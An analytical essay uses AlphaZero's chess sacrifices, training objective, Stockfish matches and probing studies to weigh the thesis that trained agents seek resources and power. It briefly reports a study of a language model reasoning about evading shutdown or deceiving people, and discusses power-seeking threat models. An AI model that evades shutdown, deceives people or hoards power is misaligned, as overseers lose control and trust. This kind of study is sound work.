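# AlphaZero's material sacrifices in chess as evidence on how trained agents value resources

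## AlphaZero's objective, material in chess, and the resource-acquisition thesis

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules of each game but no advice on how to play well. In chess it beat Stockfish, a champion program built on decades of human expertise. Its play surprised strong players because it would give up a pawn or a piece, with no prospect of winning it back soon, to make its remaining pieces more effective.

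AlphaZero's material sacrifices bear on a prediction about AI in general. Many people who study the risks of advanced AI expect capable systems to gather resources, such as money, energy and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. Chess pieces are also resources in a limited sense, since the player with more of them usually wins, yet AlphaZero gives them up. This could be a sign that agents trained to achieve a result treat resources only as a means to it, and give them up once they stop helping. How much the sacrifices support this view depends on what AlphaZero's training rewarded and on what exactly the prediction claims.

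### Material and what players give it up for

A game of chess ends in a win for one side or in a draw. A player wins by checkmating the opponent, which means attacking the king so that it cannot escape, or by reaching a position so strong that the opponent resigns. A player's material is the pieces and pawns they have on the board, usually counted in pawns. By the traditional scale, a knight or a bishop is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. These values are not part of the rules of chess. They are rough estimates based on experience, because a piece's worth depends on where it stands and what surrounds it.

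A sacrifice is the deliberate surrender of material for some other advantage, which players call compensation. Compensation can be, for example, an exposed enemy king or a head start in bringing pieces into play. Often it is activity, meaning how much a player's pieces can do. The measurable part of activity is mobility, the range of squares the pieces can reach. Sacrifices vary in size. A gambit usually offers a pawn in the opening, while giving a rook for a knight or bishop leaves a player 2 points down on the traditional scale.

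In *The Art of Sacrifice in Chess*, a book from the mid-1930s in a new edition, the Austrian grandmaster Rudolf Spielmann (2015) divided sacrifices into sham and real. In a sham sacrifice, the player can force the recovery of what was given up. In one of the book's examples, White's knight takes a pawn on the fourth move and a black knight recaptures, leaving White temporarily down a knight for a pawn. White then pushes a pawn that attacks the black knight and a black bishop together, and Black can save only one of them. Because White saw all of this in advance, Spielmann called such a transaction "only an advantageous business deal". A sacrifice that forces checkmate also counts as a sham, since the player knows the outcome before giving anything up.

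In a real sacrifice the player cannot calculate the consequences and has to trust to judgment. The Muzio Gambit is an old example: White, having already offered a pawn, castles and lets Black take a knight, all to get the other pieces into play quickly. If the attack comes to nothing, White will probably lose for lack of material. "The risk is the hallmark of the real sacrifice", in Spielmann's words. (Terminology has shifted since. Spielmann's "positional sacrifice" is a sham one with forced recovery, whereas players now tend to use the phrase for a real sacrifice that brings a lasting advantage.)

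Sham sacrifices provide very little evidence about how an agent values material, because even an agent that wanted only pieces would give up a knight for one move to get a bishop back. Real sacrifices are more informative, but whether a sacrifice is real or sham depends on how far the player can calculate. A program that examines tens of thousands of positions a second may see to the end of a variation that a grandmaster has to judge by intuition, so it may already have calculated the return on a sacrifice that looks like a gamble to spectators.

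Sound sacrifices are an ordinary part of chess. In *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI*, Maharaj and Polson (2021) checked sixteen queen sacrifices by the former world champion Anatoly Karpov against a modern version of Stockfish, and marked thirteen as optimal in their table.

### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as a function (p, v) = f(s), where s is a position. The first output, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and serves as a guess about which moves deserve attention. The value output, v, is a number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win) that estimates how the game will end.

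Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search, simulating many continuations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to high values so far, and moves that the search has seldom tried. The network estimates the value of each new position, unless the game has ended there, in which case the rules determine the value. For each move, the search averages these values over the continuations it has explored. As the averages settle, the search visits the better moves more often, and in a match AlphaZero plays the most visited move. During training it ran 800 simulations per move.

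Suppose a candidate move gives up a knight. The loss affects the search only through v. If the network still assigns high values to the positions that follow, the move's average value stays high and the search keeps returning to it. Otherwise, the average falls and the search visits the move less and less.

Training begins with a network whose settings are random and whose play is therefore random too. The program plays games against itself, which is the meaning of self-play, and scores each finished game by the rules: z = +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's settings, θ, so as to reduce a single quantity:

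l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. To minimise it over many games, the network has to set v to the average result from similar positions, which equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The middle term pulls the move probabilities p towards π, the share of visits each move received in the search, so the network learns to suggest the moves the search favoured without having to search. The last term discourages large network weights and has nothing to do with chess. DeepMind ran 700,000 training steps on 44 million games, which took about nine hours.

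That formula doesn't include material. A win with an extra queen and a win with one pawn left both score +1. The network's input has a separate layer for each type of piece on each side, so the network can learn that queens tend to go with wins, but only as a way of predicting results.

AlphaZero's designers could have added a small bonus for every capture to speed up learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, examines rewards like this, which mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. The paper gives a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads to severe misalignment. AlphaZero's reward has no such mixture, which makes the program a cleaner case than most systems whose rewards people have to write or teach by hand.

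The leading engines of the time instead scored a position by adding up features that their programmers had chosen. Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero played in 2017, counted material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and other features, with weights set by a mixture of manual and automatic tuning. The total was in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The resignation rules also used different measures. Stockfish resigned when its score was 900 centipawns behind, about the value of a queen, for ten moves in a row, while AlphaZero resigned at a win rate of 5 percent.

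An engine would rank its options the same way whether it scored them in pawns or in probability of winning. Maharaj and Polson convert a lead of c pawns into a probability of winning with the formula w = 1/(1 + 10^(−c/4)), in which w always rises with c and a one-pawn lead gives about 64 percent. Stockfish and AlphaZero differed in how they calculated the score. Stockfish used a sum in which a pawn had much the same weight whatever else was happening, so a sacrifice had to be offset by other terms in the sum or by a concrete gain found in the search. AlphaZero's network is not a sum of this kind, and the value it gives a pawn can depend on everything else on the board. Stockfish's programmers also wanted it to win, and they used the pawn unit as an approximation to winning. By 2021 Stockfish too had adopted a neural network for judging positions.

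### A choice with invented numbers

In a hypothetical position, AlphaZero can keep a pawn or give it up for piece activity. The figures here are invented. Keeping the pawn leads to a win 30 percent of the time, a draw 55 percent and a loss 15 percent, for a value of 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. Giving it up leads to a win 40 percent of the time, a draw 45 percent and a loss 15 percent, for a value of 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, so AlphaZero gives up the pawn.

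Chess players more often quote the expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. It equals (v + 1)/2, so here it rises from 0.575 to 0.625.

The calculation does not count the pawn, so the sacrifice is better simply because it turns a tenth of all games from draws into wins. Had it produced 45 percent wins, 25 percent draws and 30 percent losses, its value would have been 0.15, the same as the other move's, and AlphaZero's objective would have favored neither, though a human who badly needed a win might have chosen the sacrifice. AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, AlphaGo Zero, estimated only the probability of winning. Silver and colleagues switched to the expected result to account for draws.

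Suppose two other agents face the same position. One scores the result but also adds 0.05 for every pawn it holds. The other never gives up any material.

| Agent | Sacrifice raises the value from 0.15 to 0.25 | Sacrifice raises the value from 0.15 to 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the result | Gives up the pawn | Gives up the pawn |
| Cares about the result, plus 0.05 per pawn | Gives up the pawn | Keeps the pawn |
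| Never lets go of material | Keeps the pawn | Keeps the pawn |

Someone who saw only the first choice could rule out the hoarder but could not tell the other two apart. A sacrifice sets an upper limit on how much an agent can value material for its own sake. That limit is lower when the sacrifice is larger or the gain is smaller, but no single sacrifice brings it to zero.

AlphaZero's training formula is public, so there is less need to guess at its objective, but the habits a network learns in training can differ from that objective. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine that uses AlphaZero's method, mostly with the search switched off. They gave it puzzles with one clearly winning move and read off which move it favoured at each stage of its internal processing. The network often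 favoured the winning move partway through and then dropped it. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57 percent of the dropped solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of the puzzles the network solved. In a larger collection of 8,648 dropped solutions, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one 68.3 percent of the time. When the researchers steered its internal activity away from safe play, it recovered 71.7 percent of the solutions.

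So an objective with no material term had still produced something like reluctance to sacrifice, which a reader of the formula alone would not have predicted. This caution was about safety in general, including the king's, and perhaps not about material as such. The full engine is also less prone to it than the bare network. In 97 percent of these positions, the network's own value output rated the winning move above the one the network chose, and the search, which supplies the training target for the move probabilities, would have put almost all its weight on the winning move.

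### The thesis about resources

Something has instrumental value if it is worth having only as a means to an objective, and terminal value if it is worth having for its own sake. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates instrumental value with a chess player who wants to capture the opponent's queen because doing so makes checkmate more likely. The instrumental convergence thesis, which goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, is that agents with very different objectives will pursue some of the same means, with resources as a standard example. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also lists information, self-improvement and keeping one's options open, and suggests that many, if not all, of the proposed examples are forms of power.

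Chess examples in this literature usually support the resource-acquisition thesis. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) points out that a beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win, and will gain an advantage in pieces or position along the way.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims that statements of the thesis often combine. The first is that certain means raise the chances of success across a wide range of goals, and the second is that intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Money, for example, would serve many of a person's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and about other people. Thorstad adds that arguments about catastrophe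 need a third claim, that agents would pursue power to a degree that disempowers humanity.

The chess evidence also requires a distinction between unconditional and conditional acquisition. An agent acquires resources unconditionally if it gathers and keeps them whether or not they serve its objective, and conditionally if it does so only where this serves the objective better than the alternatives. Neither is the same as giving resources terminal value. The agent that adds 0.05 per pawn values pawns for their own sake, but still gives them up when it gains enough by doing so. An agent that placed no terminal value on resources might still hoard them out of habit, if hoarding had helped nearly every time in training.

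Careful defenders of the thesis mean the conditional version. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, compares resource-gathering agents to people who buy plane tickets. Travellers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, and they need no separate drive to buy them. The article also warns against treating convergent strategies as rules that an agent always follows, using the example of a chess program that mostly protects its pawns but gives one up whenever that makes checkmate more likely.

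### The inference from chess to AI in general

Nobody seems to have published the argument that runs from AlphaZero's sacrifices to the behaviour of trained agents at large. The closest thing is Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project, which does argue from chess programs against Omohundro. Its ground is different, though. A chess program's goal has meaning only inside the game, the post argues, so extra computing power could never lead the program to seek resources outside it. Sacrifices play no part in the reasoning. The inference that does rest on them therefore has to be a reconstruction, and a fair one might go like this:

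1. AlphaZero gives up material without forced repayment when it estimates that doing so improves the expected result.
2. Material is a resource: it helps a player to win in most positions, much as money or energy helps an agent with most goals.
3. An agent that acquired material unconditionally, or gave it large terminal value, would not behave as AlphaZero does.
4. So AlphaZero acquires material conditionally, and treats it wholly or mainly as a means.
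5. It does so because its training rewarded the result and nothing else, and because it is capable enough to tell when material is not worth keeping.
6. Advanced AI systems will resemble AlphaZero in both respects.
7. So trained agents will not acquire resources unconditionally.

DeepMind's own account supports the first premise. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AlphaZero* that the program seems to value material less than modern chess thinking does, and that it will sacrifice material early in a game for long-term gains. The step to premise 4 is sound as long as it keeps the words "wholly or mainly", because sacrifices show only an upper limit on how much the program values material. The training formula strengthens this step and could not be learned from play alone. Premise 2 is an analogy, and a critic could reply that a player who gives up a pawn for activity has only exchanged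 one resource for another.

Premise 6 is the hardest to support. The rules of chess define AlphaZero's reward exactly, and its environment contains nothing beyond the board. Language models go through several kinds of training with different signals, which may increase instrumental behaviour at one stage and reduce it at another. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one small language model at sixteen points in its training, using 76 prompts designed to draw out reasoning about things like evading shutdown or deceiving people. RLVR is reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. The share of responses showing such reasoning was 25.0 percent at the first point, after supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), rose to 46.1 percent early in the reinforcement learning, and ended at 11.8 percent.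 They treat instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis, which fits the chess case reasonably well. But they scored what the model wrote, not whether it acquired anything, and the two AI judges agreed on only about 69 percent of the labels.

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that trained agents will not gather resources unconditionally, and Arbital agrees with that. It does not show how often the conditions for gathering them are met. An agent that takes resources only when they help, but finds that they nearly always do, will behave much like one that takes them regardless.

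## The Stockfish matches and what grandmasters saw in them

AlphaZero's reputation for giving up material comes from its games against Stockfish. DeepMind released these games in two batches, in December 2017 and December 2018. In both main matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8, the 2016 computer champion, by a clear margin.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
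| AlphaZero's average score per game | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory (storage for positions it has already analysed) | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |

### The dispute over the first match

Silver and colleagues wrote in their 2017 paper that they had chosen the settings to match tournament conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, disagreed, and Doggers printed his reply in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad said that Stockfish's programmers had worked hard to make it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, which is useless when every move gets exactly one minute. He added that the version was a year old and ran more threads than anyone had properly tested, with too little hash memory for that many. He expected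 a much higher share of draws under normal conditions. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, saying that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like a laptop.

The second match answered most of this. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues let each program manage its own clock and gave Stockfish the same number of processor cores as in the computer championship. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) adds that Stockfish also had tablebases, which are databases of solved endgames. AlphaZero won all of the extra matches, which were played against a newer development version of Stockfish, against a Stockfish with a strong library of opening moves, and from the championship's starting positions. McGourty's *AlphaZero really is that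 good* (2018) notes that AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and that Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. The hardware remained hard to compare because each program ran on the kind of chip its designers had built it for.

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 percent. Better settings for Stockfish may not explain the whole rise, because strong programs draw more when they have more time per move. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, said in an interview in Sadler and Regan's *Game Changer* (2019) that late in training, 70 to 80 percent of AlphaZero's very fast games against itself ended in draws, compared with over 90 percent at tournament speed.

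The dispute matters because a sacrifice that works only against a weakened opponent may be a mistake that the opponent failed to punish. The second match makes it hard to attribute AlphaZero's success to a weakened opponent, but the most famous sacrifices come from the first match.

### Forty-nine moves behind

AlphaZero played White in the third of the ten games that DeepMind released in 2017. Silver and colleagues published the moves without either program's evaluations. The material counts below are worked out from the moves using traditional piece values, and they leave out positions in the middle of an exchange.

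AlphaZero gave up a pawn in the opening. On move 6 it pushed a centre pawn to a square where Black could take it, and after a pair of captures a black knight took a second white pawn on move 8, leaving AlphaZero one pawn behind. In return, AlphaZero gained time by attacking that knight. The knight retreated from AlphaZero's queen and a rook, then had to move again to escape an advancing pawn. By move 14 it stood at the edge of the board, where a knight reaches few squares. The pawn that had chased it there was now in Black's half and guarded two squares deep in Black's position.

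AlphaZero did not try to win its pawn back. By move 29 it had placed a rook on each of those two squares, which is strange because rooks usually work from a distance and are easy to trap among the enemy's pieces. Keene (2019), in *Game changer*, a chess column that shares its title with Sadler and Regan's book, found no decisive combination for White at this point, but Black's pieces had very little room. An exchange of bishops three moves earlier had helped White by removing a defender that Black needed to drive the rooks away.

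AlphaZero then advanced its h-pawn, the pawn on the edge of the board in front of Black's castled king. It moved the pawn on moves 31, 36 and 42, until the pawn stood close to the king and took away one of the king's escape squares. On move 44 AlphaZero let Black's queen take a second pawn. It then attacked the queen with a rook, and the queen retreated into the corner behind its own king. Sadler and Regan report that engines choose the same retreat after six hours or more of analysis, although it looks like a blunder by a program short of time.

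Then, on move 47, AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, which left it with 21 points of pieces and pawns to Stockfish's 25. Keene judged that the knight had been Stockfish's only useful active piece. Within three moves, AlphaZero's queen and remaining rook had closed in. Stockfish was still well ahead on material, but its queen, which accounted for 9 of its points, could not leave the corner without being captured, and its king could not move at all.

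The rest of the game was slow. Stockfish moved its rooks back and forth, lost two pawns, and on move 56 gave up the trapped queen for a rook. When AlphaZero recaptured on move 57, it was ahead in material for the first time in the game, after being behind for 49 moves. Stockfish resigned three moves later.

AlphaZero's pawn sacrifice on move 6 and its rook sacrifice on move 47 are different kinds of evidence. In the match it examined about 80,000 positions a second, so it had time for some five million before move 6, far too few to foresee a return fifty moves away. The pawn was therefore a real sacrifice in Spielmann's sense. The rook may not have been, because the return came within ten moves and Black had few useful replies, so AlphaZero could have calculated a good part of it.

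### How the engines judged such positions

If the ten-move resignation rule worked as described, Stockfish's score had fallen to at least 900 centipawns behind by about move 50 of the game, when it was still four points ahead in material. So Stockfish, too, could detect that its extra material was worthless once the consequences were within reach of its search.

In many games, Stockfish's evaluations seem to have registered the danger late. The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that in most of AlphaZero's wins, Stockfish evaluated its own position as fine for about 20 moves, and then the position fell apart quickly. That was a first impression, but *How AlphaZero Wins* (Mackenzie, 2017) tested something similar on the ninth released game, in which AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a piece for a pawn on move 30. Rybka, an older engine, looked eight moves ahead and scored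 the position as exactly level. Mackenzie then restarted it from a position several moves later. It gave White an edge, of 0.40 pawns, only when its search reached about fifteen moves past the sacrifice. Rybka was weaker than Stockfish 8, so these figures show the type of difficulty, not what Stockfish calculated.

Sadler and Regan print AlphaZero's own evaluation of one position from the 2018 games. AlphaZero had given up two pawns in the opening to activate its bishops, and before its 30th move it was still two pawns down with otherwise equal pieces. After it had searched just 64 positions, its expected score was 65.7 percent. By Maharaj and Polson's formula, a score of two pawns behind corresponds to about 24 percent. The comparison is rough because the formula uses an engine's complete score, not a count of pawns, but it gives an idea of how much the rest of the position outweighed the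 two pawns.

The same printout shows the search correcting the network. At first the network gave the highest probability, about 30 percent, to a bishop retreat and only 10 percent to a pawn advance that would open a line for one of the bishops. After the search had examined 64 positions, the pawn advance already had the best evaluation, 87.1 percent, and AlphaZero eventually played it.

### Activity, the enemy king and the h-pawn

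Matthew Sadler, a British grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, had access to unpublished AlphaZero games and evaluations. Their book *Game Changer* draws on 2,350 games, according to a Chess.com book review. They repeatedly describe three habits: AlphaZero makes its own pieces active and its opponent's passive, takes squares away from the enemy king, and often marches a pawn on the edge of the board, usually the h-pawn, up to the enemy king's position and leaves it there. All three appear in the game above.

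A quieter case, which they call "Endgame class", shows that AlphaZero also sacrificed material outside direct attacks. Playing Black, with material level and the queens off the board, AlphaZero had a pawn deep in White's territory that Sadler considered one of its strongest assets. It let a white knight go out of its way to capture that pawn, and used the time to advance another pawn close to White's king, which helped to shut the king into a corner. AlphaZero stayed a pawn behind for 17 moves, exchanged White's few active pieces, and won when White could not stop one last pawn from queening. Sadler had expected a more ordinary plan, which he thought would probably have worked as well.

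These observations are about moves, and inferring from them that AlphaZero values activity, or values material less, can be wrong. For example, in *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, Nielsen (2019), who heads world champion Magnus Carlsen's team of analysts, reports a statistic from *Game Changer* suggesting that AlphaZero values free squares around its king more than traditional engines do. Part of that could be an effect of winning, since a chess game ends when one king has nowhere to go, and AlphaZero's opponent was usually the one losing. The same pattern in the opening, where nobody is winning yet, is better evidence of a preference.

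Even there, the preference need not be for mobility itself. A program that maximises only its results will appear to prefer mobile pieces if mobile pieces win games. (Whether activity should also count as a resource is a separate question.) Lai gave Sadler and Regan a similar explanation. Traditional engines apply a mobility bonus in almost every position, so their programmers have to keep it small to avoid distorting the score where mobility does not matter. A neural network can learn when mobility matters a lot. Lai added that because AlphaZero maximises its expected score, it is "not so tied to keeping the material balance".

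In their 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues observed that AlphaZero gave up pieces for long-term advantage in several games. They took this to suggest that its evaluation was more fluid and depended more on context than the rules in earlier programs. They were claiming that the value of a piece varies from position to position, which the games support better than the broader claim that AlphaZero puts a low value on pieces overall. The paper does not make that broader claim.

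### Kasparov's and Hassabis's readings

In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, an editorial that accompanied the 2018 paper, the former world champion Garry Kasparov (2018) admitted he was pleased that AlphaZero's style resembled his own. He observed that AlphaZero puts piece activity ahead of material and goes for positions that look risky. He inferred that, because AlphaZero programs itself and does not inherit its programmers' prejudices, its style "reflects the truth".

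AlphaZero's sacrifices were good enough to beat a very strong engine, but that does not make them the best moves available. A program that teaches itself can also acquire biases from the accidents of its training. AlphaZero's training also produced solid play. With Black it prefers the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings in chess. Nielsen could see no reason for this except that the Berlin is a good choice, and concluded that AlphaZero will sacrifice or play solidly, depending on what the position requires. Nielsen makes the same point about a test game that began from a fixed position, explaining that AlphaZero offered a pawn because it evaluated its position as poor and had no better option. If Kasparov's "truth" means playing whatever wins, choosing the Berlin is as consistent with it as sacrificing material.

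Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and a former chess prodigy, described the games at a conference in December 2017. According to MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero’s “Alien” Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI*, he said AlphaZero sometimes makes seemingly crazy sacrifices, such as offering a bishop and a queen for a positional advantage that led to victory. In another example, it moved its queen to the corner of the board.

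The ten games released that month contain no queen sacrifice in the ordinary sense, where a player gives up the queen and at first gets much less back. The closest match is in the sixth game, on moves 36 to 39. AlphaZero's bishop took a pawn, and a black knight recaptured. AlphaZero's queen took the knight, and a black rook attacked the queen. Instead of saving it, AlphaZero took another pawn with a rook, attacking Black's queen, and the two sides captured each other's queens. AlphaZero had offered a bishop and a queen, but within four moves it had regained their full value and won two extra pawns. Spielmann would have called that a sham sacrifice. Hassabis may have had an unreleased game in mind, or the reporter may have compressed his remark.

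The other example is from the tenth game, where AlphaZero moved its queen to the corner on move 26. That game does contain a real sacrifice, a knight that Black's king took on move 19. AlphaZero was five points behind in material at one stage and drew level only on move 39. This game would have been a better illustration of what Hassabis was describing.

Hassabis also speculated about the cause, suggesting that AlphaZero benefits from not following the usual approach of giving each piece a value and trying to minimise losses. DeepMind did build the program without assigning values to the pieces, but a network can learn such values on its own, and a handful of sacrifices cannot show whether this one did. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik later compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, which gives more direct evidence.

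### Which games the public has seen

AlphaZero won all ten games in the first release. Mackenzie called them "a very biased selection" at the time and assumed DeepMind had picked the best of the 28 wins. Mackenzie thought three of the ten depended on a piece sacrifice whose compensation took at least 15 or 20 moves to appear.

The second release was broader, with 110 games from the main match and 100 from the championship's starting positions. It included draws and losses. McGourty reports that Sadler chose the first ten games of each set as favourites. These games got the videos and most of the attention. Neither McGourty nor ChessBase says how DeepMind chose the other 190. Nearly nine-tenths of the main match remained unpublished.

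People who looked beyond the favourite games had a more mixed impression. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, writing for the Internet Chess Club (2018), found plenty of "mind-numbing maneuvers" and repeated positions in a handful of the new games, along with attacks that humans would consider very risky. Nielsen thinks the first ten games did a lot to create AlphaZero's image as an aggressive player, but that the later games fit it too.

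Nobody seems to have published a count of how often AlphaZero was behind in material in these matches, or for how long. This is a serious gap, because claims about what it tends to do rest on favourite games. A useful count would leave out exchanges in progress and cover draws and losses as well as wins. It would also need a comparison, such as how often Stockfish was behind without having lost the material by force. Both programs might sacrifice often, with AlphaZero staying behind for longer.

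Selecting which games to publish weakens some conclusions more than others. The game with the trapped queen shows that AlphaZero sometimes stays behind in material for dozens of moves when it expects to do better that way, and this would hold even if many of the unpublished games were uneventful draws. But that game can't show how readily AlphaZero sacrifices material in general, or how small an improvement in its chances is enough for it to do so.

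Nobody appears to have studied whether AlphaZero's defeats involved sacrifices, which is another gap in the evidence. AlphaZero lost six games in the 2018 match, and it had lost others in 2017, in extra matches that started from popular openings. With Black in one line of the Sicilian Defence, it won three games and lost seven, according to ChessBase's *Alpha Zero comparing orang utans and apples*. Collections of wins leave out any sacrifices that failed in these games. A failed sacrifice is as good a sign as a successful one that AlphaZero readily gave up material, but it counts against the idea that the program could tell when material was worth keeping.

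### Gambits before AlphaZero

Human masters have played like this for a long time. Even the opening pawn sacrifice in the game with the trapped queen had been played before. Keene marks Black's 15th move as the first new one and lists three alternatives that others had tried. Benjamin, who had written a book chapter on the subject, says that grandmasters treat material as just one feature of a position and often give some up for the initiative without seeing an immediate gain. He saw AlphaZero's play as the same philosophy taken much further. Experts were surprised that it worked against Stockfish. A human opponent under attack gets nervous and makes mistakes, but an engine does not get nervous, and Nielsen recalls that most experts would have said nobody could beat one with a long-term sacrifice.

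This history matters for the fifth step of the argument from chess to AI, which attributes AlphaZero's willingness to sacrifice material to training that rewarded only results. Human players sacrifice too, although most of them learned as beginners that a knight is worth three pawns. Stockfish's programmers gave it a material count, yet a modern version evaluated most of Karpov's queen sacrifices favorably. Agents developed in quite different ways arrive at the same kind of move, so the move alone cannot show how an agent was developed.

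## How AlphaZero learned to value material

After the first Stockfish match, Hassabis suggested that AlphaZero benefits from not giving each piece a value. A study he later co-wrote found that the network had learned such values by itself. For this study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained the program again from scratch, saved copies of the network during training and examined what each copy had learned. The training ran for a million steps, compared with 700,000 originally. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) published a revised version under the same title, with some different results on timing. Both versions examine the network without the search that AlphaZero adds when it plays.

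### Reading chess concepts from the network

The network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which passes 16,384 numbers to the next. To find out what these numbers contain, the researchers used probes. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a chess concept, such as Stockfish's score for king safety, from the numbers at one layer:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers chose the weights to minimize the squared error on 100,000 positions, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. Its score, r², is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

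A probe can only add up numbers, so it cannot compute much about a chess position. If it predicts a concept accurately, the network must already have done most of the calculation. The researchers fitted a separate probe for every concept, layer and saved copy of the network. They also fitted probes to the raw board input and to an untrained network, to check that training had made the difference. They took 93 of the concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and wrote another 116 themselves.

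AlphaZero was trained without human games or Stockfish evaluations, yet its network learned to represent much of the chess knowledge that Stockfish's programmers had coded by hand. Early in training, the probes could hardly estimate Stockfish's total score. They began to improve after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards they reached an r² above 0.75 by the tenth layer.

Probes have a serious weakness, which McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. They detect correlation, so a probe for king safety might be detecting something else that usually goes with it. Even if the network does represent king safety, it may not use that information to choose moves. Researchers usually test this by altering the network's internal activity and checking whether its output changes, but McGrath and colleagues did not.

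### From piece counts to the value output

A second method comes closer to the question of what AlphaZero prefers, because it looks at the value output, v, which guides the search. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict v from a short list of concepts, c, with the formula

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

The function tanh, which the network also uses in its final step, turns any number into one between −1 and +1, the range of v. To estimate piece values, the researchers set c to five numbers: how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move has than the opponent. They used only positions in which at least one of these numbers was not zero. After finding the weights that brought v̂ closest to v, they divided each weight by the weight for a pawn.

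Suppose the weight is 0.2 for a pawn and nine times that, 1.8, for a queen (both numbers are invented). A player who is one pawn ahead gets a value of tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, and a player who is a queen ahead gets tanh(1.8), or about 0.95. A second extra queen raises the value only to about 0.999. Under this formula, extra material can therefore matter less and less to a player who is already winning.

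After 128,000 training steps, the average values AlphaZero's network placed on the pieces had settled close to those taught to beginners: 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

Dividing by the pawn's weight leaves only the ratios between pieces. If the pawn's weight in the example were halved to 0.1 and every other piece's weight were also halved, the ratios would be the same, but material would count for much less against everything else on the board. So these ratios do not settle whether AlphaZero values material less than human players do, which its games led many people to think.

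The weights are also averages over positions from human games, which the researchers drew from a ChessBase archive. Using one fixed set of positions allowed a fair comparison between copies of the network, since the copies would have produced very different games themselves. But AlphaZero steers towards positions that humans tend to avoid, and its piece values may be different there. The formula also doesn't separate material from the advantages that usually come with it. A player who is a rook ahead often has the safer king and the more active pieces as well, and because the formula contains only piece counts, the rook's weight includes the value of those advantages.

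### Material comes first

The researchers addressed part of this last problem by rerunning the prediction with six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, threats and space. The space score depends on how many safe squares a player has in the centre of their own half. They put all six scores on a common scale so the weights were comparable.

In the 2021 version of McGrath and colleagues' paper, material begins to predict the value output at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility follow from about 32,000. The revision averages over three training runs and reports a statistically significant weight for material earlier, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility become significant only after 8,000 steps, and their weights grow substantially only from 32,000. The versions differ on space, which becomes predictive late in the first and at the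 same time as material in the second. In both, the network does most of its learning about the importance of material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, within the first 3 percent of training. At 25,000 steps, its choice of opening move is still close to random.

The training procedure suggests how this preference could arise. AlphaZero begins with at least 30,000 games of random moves. In such games, a side with an extra queen will presumably deliver checkmate by chance more often than its opponent. Training penalises wrong predictions of the result, so the network learns to give a higher value to positions with more material. The search then favours moves that win or keep material, and the network learns to suggest those moves. Every 1,000 training steps, a newer copy of the network starts generating the games, so the next games contain fewer pointless losses of pieces.

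There are also reasons to expect AlphaZero to learn the value of material before that of mobility or king safety. Piece counts are easy to compute from the input, and the benefit of a capture appears sooner. McGrath and colleagues note that early in training, when the network rates nearly all moves as equally promising, the search is divided among too many moves to look far ahead. It can find a move that wins a knight, but it cannot detect that a well-placed knight will decide the game 30 moves later.

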